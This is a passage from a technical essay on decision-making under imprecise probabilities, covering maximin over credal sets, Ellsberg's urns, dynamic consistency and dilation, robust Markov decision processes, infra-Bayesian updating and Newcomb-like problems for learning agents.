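Maximin selects bet 5, which an agent that knew the probability of heads would never choose. Bet 2 is best when that probability is below 0.4, bet 3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 above 2/3. Bet 5 is maximal because no other single bet beats it at every probability in the range, but a mixture of bets 2 and 3 does. An agent that takes bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if it lands tails. Troffaes counts this in favour of E-admissibility, which rules out any option that a mixture beats in this way. If the available options already include all mixtures, maximality and E-admissibility agree.

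With a permissive rule, the designer can infer from a long list of acceptable options that the evidence does not settle the choice, because the list shrinks as the set of distributions shrinks. Maximin lacks this advantage because it usually returns a single option even under complete ignorance. The options left on a permissive list are incomparable, not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a small improvement breaks a tie between equally good options but may leave incomparable ones incomparable. If an honest stranger offered 10.1 instead of 10, accepting would still be better than checking at some probabilities in the range and worse at others.

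The philosopher Adam Elga objected that permissive rules allow foolish combinations of choices. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. But each bet alone is incomparable with refusing it, so an agent that considers them one at a time may refuse both. A maximin agent that judges each bet separately must refuse both. In this example, the agent can avoid the problem by evaluating policies that cover both offers. Accepting both then beats refusing both under every distribution, so no rule described here would recommend refusing both. Evaluating whole policies does not by itself ensure that an agent keeps to its plan after it learns something new.

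A machine with a permissive rule also needs a way to pick from the list. If it picks at random, it may accept the stranger's offer, whose worst-case value is −23. If it picks the listed option with the highest worst-case value, it checks.

### Ellsberg's urns and the axioms of maximin

The usual argument for expected utility starts from axioms about preferences. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people deliberately violate those axioms.

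In one version, urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A bettor chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences. If one colour is more likely than the other in urn B, betting on that colour from urn B should be the best of the four bets. If both colours are equally likely, all four bets should be equally good.

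A credal set accounts for the pattern. Let $100 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0, and suppose the probability of black in urn B lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Each bet on urn B then has a worst-case expected utility of 0.3, while each bet on urn A has an expected utility of 0.5. The rules that use no probabilities cannot explain the preference, because all four bets have the same best and worst payoffs.

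Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published in final form in 1989, identified the axioms that lead to maximin over a credal set. Some of the axioms concern mixtures, where a random device with known odds decides which of two options the agent gets. In words, the six axioms are:

- The agent can compare any two options, and if it likes one at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
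- If one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture is worse.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
- Mixing two options, in the same proportion, with something whose value is the same in every state does not change which of them the agent prefers. This is certainty-independence.
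- If the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. This is uncertainty aversion.
- The agent is not indifferent among all options.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions, it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

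Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two options with any third option leaves the preference between them unchanged. Certainty-independence requires this only when the third option has the same value in every state. For example, the agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B. If each bet is mixed half-and-half with the bet on red, the bet on red stays the same, but the bet on black becomes a gamble that wins with probability 1/2 whichever ball is drawn, which is as good as a bet on urn A. Under full independence, the agent would have to remain indifferent, and so value urn B as highly as urn A. But the agent may reasonably prefer the mixed gamble, because it hedges against the unknown proportion of colors in urn B.

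The theorem gives a reason to use this form of rule, but not to use any particular set. The set comes from the agent's preferences, and two agents with the same evidence could satisfy all six axioms with sets of very different widths. The set can also have only one member, in which case the rule is ordinary expected utility.

It is also unclear how much the urn experiments support the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) attribute the usual choices to a habit of suspicion, since people who offer bets often have some advantage. The subject behaves as if somebody could rig the odds, and a game with ordinary probabilities can reproduce that behaviour. If they are right, the choices are a mistake in a laboratory where nobody has rigged the urn, but would be sensible when a capable counterpart has filled it.

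### Games in which the worst case is exact

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. In such a game the counterpart has every reason to bring about the agent's worst case, so planning for it is an accurate forecast of a competent opponent. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 makes this precise. For a game with two players and finitely many moves,

max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *U*(*x*, *y*) = min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *U*(*x*, *y*),

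where *x* and *y* are the players' randomised strategies and *U* is the agent's expected utility. The left side is the most that the agent can guarantee itself. The right side is the lowest level to which the counterpart can hold the agent. Because they are equal, an agent that plays maximin gives up nothing against an opponent who plays well.

In matching pennies, the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent shows heads with probability *p*, the counterpart's best reply is to show whichever side the agent is less likely to show, and the agent's expected payoff is −|2*p* − 1|. This is −1 if the agent always shows the same side and reaches its maximum of 0 at *p* = 1/2. The counterpart can hold the agent to 0 by showing each side with probability 1/2, so the value of the game is 0.

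Two of the other rules can do badly in this game. A Hurwicz agent scores each definite side at 2α − 1 and the coin toss at 0, so if α is above 1/2 it prefers a definite side, and a good predictor will beat it every time. E-admissibility permits always showing heads, since that is the best reply to an opponent who favours heads. Minimax regret recommends the coin toss.

The theorem also applies to credal sets. When the agent can randomise over a finite menu, its maximin policy is a best response to some distribution in the set, called the least favourable distribution. For the six bets on the coin, this distribution gives heads a probability of 0.4. Bets 2 and 3 are then both worth 2.4, no other bet is worth more, and a suitable mixture of the two is worth at least 2.4 throughout the range. The odd-looking bet 5 was the maximin choice only because the menu left out mixtures. For the stranger's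 offer, the least favourable distribution gives a 0.3 probability that the stranger is hostile. The agent has no reason to randomise in this case, because accepting and checking both turn out worse if the stranger is hostile. A maximin agent that can randomise therefore acts like a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior, except that the prior depends on the menu.

### Randomising against a counterpart that foresees the draw

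All of this assumes that the counterpart chooses before it can learn the result of the agent's random draw, though it may know the odds. In matching pennies, it gains nothing from knowing that the agent uses a fair coin. But if it foresees every toss, the agent loses 1 per round. If it foresees the toss in a fraction *q* of rounds and guesses in the rest, the agent loses *q* per round on average.

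The best choice among the coin bets can change if an adversary learns which bet the agent has drawn and then sets the probability of heads anywhere in the range. The adversary sets it to 0.7 if the agent drew bet 2, which is then worth 1.2, and to 0.28 if the agent drew bet 3, which is then worth 2.28. The mixture now yields 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.28 = 2.064, less than the 2.35 from bet 5. On any menu, when the counterpart foresees the draw, a mixture is worth the weighted average of its components' worst-case values, so it cannot exceed the highest of those values.

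This problem arises in practice because programs usually generate random numbers from a formula and a starting seed. A counterpart that knows both can compute every draw in advance. A designer who cannot keep the draw secret should compare definite options by their worst-case values, without randomising.

### The case against maximin

John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, is the best-known attack on maximin. Rawls had argued that people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it would use maximin. Harsanyi replied that the rule leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because dying in a plane crash is worse than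 having a poor job, maximin selects the New York job however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement, because behaviour should not depend entirely on a bad event when its probability is tiny. He grants that the rule sometimes gives reasonable advice, but says this happens only when its recommendations do about as well in expected utility as the best available option.

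His examples concern maximin over outcomes, which uses no information about probabilities. Maximin over a credal set is less rigid because it can use bounds on them. Suppose the New York job has utility 1, the Chicago job 10 and death −1,000,000. If records of past flights support an upper bound of one in a million on the probability of a crash, the Chicago job has a worst-case expected utility of about 9, and the agent takes the flight. It would stay in New York only if the upper bound exceeded about nine in a million. The objection still applies when the credal set places no useful upper bound on the probability of a crash.

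Matching pennies also complicates his claim that maximin is reasonable only where it agrees with expected utility. If an agent thinks both sides are equally likely, every strategy has an expected utility of 0, so tossing a coin and showing heads every time both agree with expected utility in his sense. Expected utility therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin toss, which a better predictor cannot exploit.

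A related objection is that assuming the least favourable distribution for every unknown treats the physical world as an opponent, when the weather, for example, does not respond to a farmer's plans. The designer can meet much of this objection by assigning ordinary probabilities to physical facts, such as the reliability of the robot's grip, and using the set of distributions only for the counterpart. Some physical unknowns have no reliable probability either, though, and the only reason to use a worst-case rule for those is caution, since there is no opponent.

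Maximin can also waste value when the counterpart is not hostile. Suppose two agents can each contribute to a joint project. Each gains 10 if both contribute, a lone contributor loses 2, and an agent that holds back gets 0. Neither gains from the other's failure. But if each regards any probability of the other contributing as possible, contributing has a worst-case value of −2, so both hold back and forgo a combined gain of 20. A less friendly counterpart may also exploit the agent's caution by threatening it with its worst outcome.

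### Replies and what they cost

The usual reply is to narrow the set of probabilities. In the joint project, contributing is worthwhile if the other agent contributes with probability above 1/6, so each agent needs only enough evidence to rule out lower probabilities. This works only if the evidence helps predict what the counterpart will do now, and the contractor's 201 honest jobs did not.

Another reply is to combine a single best estimate with the worst case. Ellsberg proposed a rule that gives weight ρ to an option's expected utility under the agent's best estimate and weight 1 − ρ to its worst-case expected utility. For the stranger's offer, suppose the best estimate of *h* is 0.02 and the range is still 0.01 to 0.3. Accepting then scores 7.8ρ − 23(1 − ρ) and checking scores 6.76ρ + 3.4(1 − ρ), so the agent accepts only if ρ is above about 0.96. Even considerable trust in the estimate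 does not justify skipping the check, because the gain from skipping it is so small compared with the possible loss.

An agent can also hold a prior over several credal sets, as infra-Bayesian agents do. Suppose *h* is between 0.01 and 0.02 under one hypothesis and can take any value from 0 to 1 under another. With weight *w* on the narrow hypothesis, accepting is worth 7.8*w* − 100(1 − *w*) and checking is worth 6.76*w* − 5(1 − *w*). The agent accepts once *w* exceeds about 0.989. For a single decision, this is equivalent to using one intermediate credal set, so the designer has to choose *w* instead of a range. The prior is more useful when the agent deals with many strangers, because it can shift weight between hypotheses as it learns.

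A defender of maximin can also accept that caution may lower expected utility in exchange for protection against a hostile counterpart. If the true probability of hostility is 0.01, an agent that checks has an expected utility 2.02 lower than one that accepts. If the probability is 0.3, its expected utility is 26.4 higher. Someone who wants to guarantee a minimum level of performance may find this trade-off worthwhile, though experiments are needed to show how much expected utility the agent would give up in realistic tasks.

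The floor need not be as high as possible. In *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, Savochkin studies a decision maker who has a default option and computes the expected utility of every alternative under each plausible prior. The decision maker then discards any alternative that cannot guarantee a chosen level of utility relative to the default. If the default is to decline and the required level is 0, checking passes but accepting the stranger's offer does not. If the required level is −25, accepting also passes, and an agent whose best guess for *h* is 0.02 could then accept. The designer can choose how large an expected loss to tolerate and let the agent pursue value within that limit.

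Such a floor applies to expected utility, so it does not protect the agent in every case. The agent that checks still loses 5 whenever the stranger is hostile. If that loss is unacceptable, the designer has to set the floor on outcomes instead, and the agent has to decline.

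## Planning and updating over time

The stranger's offer called for a single decision, but an agent that deals with a counterpart for longer makes many of its choices after learning something. Maximin may recommend one choice before the agent learns it and a different one afterwards, even if the agent had allowed for everything it learns.

### A plan the agent abandons

This example again uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1 and has nothing to decide. Otherwise the agent is told "not yellow", names red or black, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

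Let *q* be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has 2/3 − *q*. Before the draw, the agent compares two policies. If it plans to name black, it wins on every black or yellow ball, so its expected utility is 2/3 for any *q*. If it plans to name red, it wins on every red or yellow ball, so its expected utility is 1 − *q*, which is only 1/3 if the urn contains no yellow balls. A maximin agent therefore plans to name black.

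Now the agent hears "not yellow". The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *q*), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black becomes *q*/(1/3 + *q*), which lies between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case value is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent names red. It thus follows the policy it rejected before the draw because that policy guaranteed only half as much.

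An agent is dynamically consistent if learning something never gives it a reason to abandon a plan that it judged best beforehand. This agent is not dynamically consistent, and if it foresees the problem, it will pay up to 1/3 for a device that names black on its behalf, or up to 1/3 to avoid hearing the announcement. A Bayesian avoids this problem because, for any single value of *q*, the announcement doesn't change whether black or red is better. Black is better if *q* is above 1/3, and red is better if it is below.

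*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) pairs a problem of this kind with a second one in which yellow pays nothing. In the second problem, before the draw, naming red guarantees 1/3 and naming black guarantees 0, so the agent plans to name red and does so. After the agent hears "not yellow", the two problems offer the same bets on the same balls. An agent that considers only what can still happen must therefore name the same colour in both, but an agent that keeps to its plans must name black in the first and red in the second.

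In decision theory, consequentialism means considering only what can still happen, and is unrelated to the moral theory of that name. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) states that anyone averse to unknown probabilities must generally give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. In the study, people made choices before and after receiving a signal in a variation of Ellsberg's urn experiment. Most subjects who were neutral about unknown probabilities satisfied both principles, while most who were averse to them violated at least one.

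### Dilation

Before the announcement, the agent knew that the probability of red was exactly 1/3. Afterwards it could say only that the probability was between 1/3 and 1, a widening called dilation.

In an example by the philosopher Roger White, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, the agent's range of probabilities widens whatever the agent observes. Someone takes a statement X about which the agent knows nothing and paints over the heads and tails markings on a fair coin. They write whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They then toss the coin and let the agent see which statement is on top, but the agent can't tell which side is heads. If *x* is the probability that X is true, the probability of heads is *x* if X is on top and 1 − *x* if not-X is. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads goes from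 exactly 1/2 to that whole range, whichever statement is on top.

Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails. Before the agent looks at the coin, the bet is worth 0.5. Afterward, its worst-case value is −2, so the agent refuses it. A maximin agent would therefore pay up to 0.5 not to look. For a Bayesian, free information never lowers expected utility, a result I. J. Good published in 1967.

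White regards dilation as a sign that imprecise probabilities are defective. He argues that because the agent knows in advance that its probability for heads will soon cover the whole range, that probability should cover the whole range already. Defenders answer that each distribution in the set is updated sensibly on the evidence. Somebody who is sure that X is true should conclude from seeing X on top that the coin landed heads, somebody who is sure that X is false should conclude that it landed tails, and the agent does not know which of them is right.

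This explains why the range widens, but it does not remove the disadvantage. A counterpart that controls what the agent sees could use true statements to persuade the agent to give up a good bet. If the counterpart has filled the urn with 30 red and 60 black balls, telling the agent "not yellow" reduces the agent's chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

### Fixing the policy in advance

The simplest fix is to choose a complete policy once, by its worst-case value, and then carry it out. Because the agent never re-evaluates its options, it names black as planned and keeps its guarantee of 2/3.

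One drawback is the amount of computation required. If the agent has two actions at each step and makes one of two observations after each action, a deterministic policy for *T* steps specifies an action at each of 2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 decision points. There are 128 such policies for three steps and about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup> for ten. The designer also has to list every possible observation beforehand, and a counterpart more capable than the agent is likely to do something that is not on the list.

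*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider 2002) describes a compromise that Hansen and Sargent brought to economics from the engineering theory of robust control. The agent starts with every distribution within a certain distance of a reference model, then finds the best plan and that plan's worst-case distribution. After each observation, it keeps only the distributions that are no further from the reference model than the worst-case distribution now is. In almost every future, the agent then has no reason to abandon its plan. Its comparisons between other options may still be inconsistent, and two agents with the same evidence but different plans may keep different sets of distributions.

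### Letting the adversary choose afresh

Epstein and Schneider's own proposal keeps consequentialism and restricts the credal set instead. For each history, the designer specifies which probabilities are possible for the next observation. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that can be assembled from these one-step probabilities, even when they come from different members of the set. If an agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms after every history, then under standard assumptions the agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it applies Bayes' rule to each member.

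The urn's set is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the probability of red after that announcement. An adversary who can choose from each range separately can start with an urn that has no yellow balls, then switch to one that has no black balls once the agent has heard "not yellow". The ball is then certainly red, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1.

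Under this larger set, the plan to name black has a worst-case value of 0, because of the switch, and the plan to name red has a worst-case value of 1/3. The agent plans to name red and does so, which makes it consistent, but it guarantees itself only 1/3, the same as the agent that broke its plan. In Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn, where the probability of the colour corresponding to black is between 1/6 and 1/2, the guarantee of the originally better plan falls from 2/3 to 4/9, below the other plan's value of 1/2.

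Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that this reversal makes dynamic consistency problematic in the urn example. They defend rectangular sets for problems that people naturally describe one step at a time. They also distinguish the set of distributions an agent believes possible from the set that represents its preferences, which may be larger because it reflects planning backwards from the end.

Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", the original set would already be rectangular, since the probability of red is fixed and the split between black and yellow is unconstrained. A designer who relies on rectangularity has to know what the agent will learn first, and an adversary may be able to change the order.

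Another of Epstein and Schneider's examples shows how much the adversary's additional power matters. A quantity moves up or down by 1 at each step, the probability of an upward move is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet pays 1 if the first two moves go in different directions. If the probability is unknown but the same at both steps, the bet wins with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at least 0.48. If an adversary can choose a new probability after seeing the first move, it can make a repeat more likely and reduce the probability of winning to 0.4. The lower figure is right for a counterpart that adapts, but needlessly pessimistic if the probability is a physical constant.

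### Robust dynamic programming

In return, rectangularity makes long problems manageable. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In 2005, Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such a process when each state *s* and action *a* has a set *P*(*s*, *a*) of possible distributions over the next state. If the adversary can choose separately from each set, the worst-case value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

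*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*p* in *P*(*s*, *a*)</sub> Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *p*(*s′*) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)].

Here *r* is the reward for the step and γ, a number below 1, is the discount applied to later rewards. The agent can work backwards one step at a time, so it never has to list whole policies.

Suppose an agent depends on a machine supplied by a contractor. Running it hard earns 1 a day, after which it breaks down permanently with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Running it gently earns 0.6 a day, with a breakdown probability between 0 and 0.1. A broken machine earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The adversary always chooses the higher breakdown probability, so running hard is worth 1 + 0.63*V* and running gently is worth 0.6 + 0.81*V*, where *V* is the value of a working machine the next day. Applying the equation repeatedly from *V* = 0 gives these values.

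| Days remaining | Run hard today | Run gently today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 2.99 | 3.16 |

With four days or fewer remaining, the agent should run the machine hard, and with five or more it should run it gently.

The literature distinguishes two degrees of rectangularity, which differ in whether the adversary can respond to the agent's action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*, and the agent does not know *p*. If the adversary must set *p* for both actions at once, the agent can reach the good state half the time by tossing a coin to pick an action. The set of possible transition probabilities is then s-rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses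 separately in each state. If the adversary can also choose separately for each action, the set is sa-rectangular. The adversary then sends the agent to the bad state whatever the agent does, so tossing a coin does not help, just as it did not help against a counterpart that foresees every toss.

Without either property, the equation generally fails. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which this kind of step-by-step calculation works whatever the rewards are. Some other sets allow it when rewards do not depend on the next state, but in those cases a rectangular set gives the same values. For arbitrary sets, the best policy may depend on the whole history, and even finding the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known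 method does it efficiently for every large problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a hard case in which the agent has only one action, so all the difficulty lies in finding the worst distribution.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the difficulty to links between states. What the adversary does in one state limits what it can do in another, so the problem does not split into steps. The paper recovers the step-by-step equations for any compact set by letting the adversary choose again at every state in light of the history, which in effect removes these links.

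*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) recounts Iyengar's comparison of an adversary that must use the same distribution each time the agent takes a given action in a given state with one that may change it. For sa-rectangular uncertainty sets, both do equal harm to an agent whose choices depend only on the current state. An agent that remembers its history can do better against the fixed adversary, because it can learn which distribution it faces. But computing the best policy against the fixed adversary is NP-hard, so the value against the changing adversary serves as a lower bound on the value against the fixed one.

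### Keeping the value of the branches ruled out

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the original credal set and gives up consequentialism. Diffractor and Kosoy found no satisfactory way to update a plain set of environments, so they attached more information to each member. An a-measure is a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor and *b* is a constant. It gives an option with utility function *f* the value *m*(*f*) + *b*, where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the utilities weighted by *m*. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and an option's value is the lowest that any of them gives it. An ordinary credal set is the case where every scale factor is 1 and every constant is 0.

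When the agent makes an observation, each pair changes as follows:

(*m*, *b*) → (*m* restricted to what the agent observed, *b* + the value under *m* of the branches ruled out).

In the urn, *m* starts with weights of 1/3 on red, *q* on black and 2/3 − *q* on yellow, and the constant *b* starts at 0. Observing "not yellow" removes the weight on yellow. Because yellow would have paid 1, the update adds that weight, 2/3 − *q*, to *b*. The two extreme members are enough to find the lowest values.

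| Contents of the urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Value of naming black | Value of naming red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 60 yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 red, 60 black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Naming black is worth 2/3 and naming red 1/3, the same as before the draw, so the agent names black. Two rows are enough because the update is linear and creates no new extreme points. For the same reason, software can store an infradistribution as a finite list.

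The agent then renormalises so that an option that always pays 0 is worth 0 and an option that always pays 1 is worth 1. It subtracts the value of the first option from every value, then divides by the difference between the values of the two options. In the urn example, the two options are already worth 0 and 1, so nothing changes.

The update needs the utility function because the constant is the expected utility from branches that can no longer occur. If yellow pays *t* instead of 1, where 0 < *t* < 1, the constant is *t*(2/3 − *q*). Before renormalisation, naming black is then worth 2*t*/3 and naming red is worth 1/3, so the agent names black only if *t* is above 1/2. At *t* = 0, the constants are zero and the agent names red. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* explains that the update in that case is Bayes' rule applied to each distribution, except that all the distributions share one scaling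 factor.

The constant also depends on what the agent would have done in the other branches. Diffractor and Kosoy show this with an agent that sees a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it receives 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin shows tails, it receives 0.5 whatever it says. The agent does not know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

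| On seeing heads | On seeing tails | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| says "tails" | says "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| says "heads" | says "tails" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| says "heads" | says "heads" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| says "tails" | says "heads" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The best policy is to say "tails" every time. If the coin shows heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, both answers have a worst-case value of 0, so it has no reason to follow that policy. With the infra-Bayesian update, an agent that would have said "tails" on seeing tails adds a constant of 0.5 to its value under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Its worst-case value is then 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads". If the agent would have said "heads" on seeing tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25, and "heads" is the better answer.

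With a single distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. If the observation had probability *P*(*L*) and the constant is *c*, an option that pays 0 everywhere is worth *c* and one that pays 1 everywhere is worth *P*(*L*) + *c*. Renormalising an option with utility *f* therefore subtracts *c* from its value and divides the result by *P*(*L*), which gives the conditional expectation of *f*. The constant cancels because it is the same for every option. With several distributions, the constant differs between them, so it can change which one is worst.

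The agent's guarantee still applies to the whole draw, so the value of 2/3 after "not yellow" is not the probability that black will win. If the urn has no black balls, the ball must be red and naming black will lose. But the draw from that urn would have been yellow two times in three, and the agent counts those wins. The agent also still has to plan, because it must know what it would have done in the other branches before it can store their value.

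### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

Some philosophers conclude from problems with sequences of choices that a rational agent should not have imprecise probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues this from the two bets described in the previous section. Bet A loses 10 if a proposition H is true and wins 15 if it is false, and bet B does the reverse. The agent knows that it will be offered A and then immediately B, and that it will learn nothing about H in between.

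An agent with a single probability for H accepts A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent never refuses both bets. If its probability for H is instead the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain runs from −5 to 12.5 for A alone and from −7.5 to 10 for B alone. A permissive rule therefore lets the agent refuse both bets and miss the certain gain of 5 from accepting both. Elga considers it obvious that refusing both is irrational and offers no argument for this premise.

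Elga then considers rules that would prevent an agent from refusing both bets. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, but evidence too vague to fix a probability should not fix exact betting odds either. Its range could narrow whenever it acts, so that refusing A leaves it believing that H has a probability of at least 0.6. But then somebody who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain. Finally, the agent could plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has refused A or was never offered it, so he sees no reason why rationality should require different choices in the two cases.

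Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga evaluates each bet in isolation. A maximin agent that looks ahead sees that if it accepts A, it will also accept B, because B turns a possible loss into a certain gain of 5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B and gain nothing. It therefore accepts both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that maximin escapes his argument and credits Sahlin and Weirich with the explanation. He adds that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as it does in the urn example.

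Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they accept permissive rules, which allow an agent to refuse both bets but don't require it, and they note that Elga's argument, if valid, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Isaac Levi had already accepted that an agent need not act on the same distribution in two separate decisions. For a machine, I find the appeal to looking ahead more useful, since a designer has no reason to leave a guaranteed gain to chance.

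Looking ahead does not solve the urn problem, though. An agent may foresee that it will name red, but it has no earlier choice that could prevent this unless somebody sells it a way to bind itself or to avoid the announcement. Sally's case also applies more directly to the urn than to the bets. After "not yellow", an infra-Bayesian agent names black if yellow would have paid 1 and red if yellow would have paid nothing, even though the outcomes that are still possible are the same either way.

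Elga's objection assumes that an agent's reasons concern only what is still to come. A designer who wants a policy to perform well over all possible draws can reject that assumption, because the designer also cares about the yellow draws. But if the designer switches the agent on only after the announcement, the agent's task never included yellow draws, and a maximin agent should name red.

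## Deciding when the counterpart predicts the agent

A counterpart that can predict the agent may arrange the situation based on the agent's plan, whereas the contents of the urn in the urn problems did not depend on that plan. The environments described so far respond only to the history and the latest action, but a policy-dependent environment also responds to the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

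*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tests two driving styles by choosing at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving does better in the experiment because it prevents accidents. But once careful cars are common, drivers learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

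*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that simulate the agent and react to what it would have done. It argues that an agent must reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average across many such environments.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1. An opaque box holds 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already made its prediction and left.

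| Agent's choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent that takes only the opaque box finds it full with probability *a*, so it expects 10*a*. An agent that takes both finds the opaque box full only if the predictor was wrong, so it expects 10(1 − *a*) + 1 = 11 − 10*a*. The two are equal when 20*a* = 11, so taking one box has the higher expected payoff if *a* is above 0.55. In the usual version of the problem, with $1,000 in the transparent box and $1 million in the opaque box when it is full, the threshold is 0.5005.

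However, taking both boxes gives 1 more in each column of the table. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, so it recommends taking both. The agent's choice cannot change the probability *p* that the opaque box is full, so its expected payoff is 10*p* from taking only that box and 10*p* + 1 from taking both. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it took that action, which leads to the calculation with *a*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also tests a simulated agent on this problem, and says that neither theory captures the causal structure accurately.

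### What value-based learners do

Bell and colleagues studied how ordinary value-based learning algorithms behave in such an environment. These algorithms estimate the reward that follows each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the learner takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor, which knows *p* but not the result of the learner's random draw, fills the opaque box with the same probability. The learner then earns 10*p* on average when it takes one box and 10*p* + 1 when it takes both. Its overall average is *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 1) = 1 + 9*p*, which is highest when it always takes one box. But at every value of *p*, the learner estimates that taking both earns 1 more than taking one. It therefore takes both more and more often, and its average reward falls towards 1.

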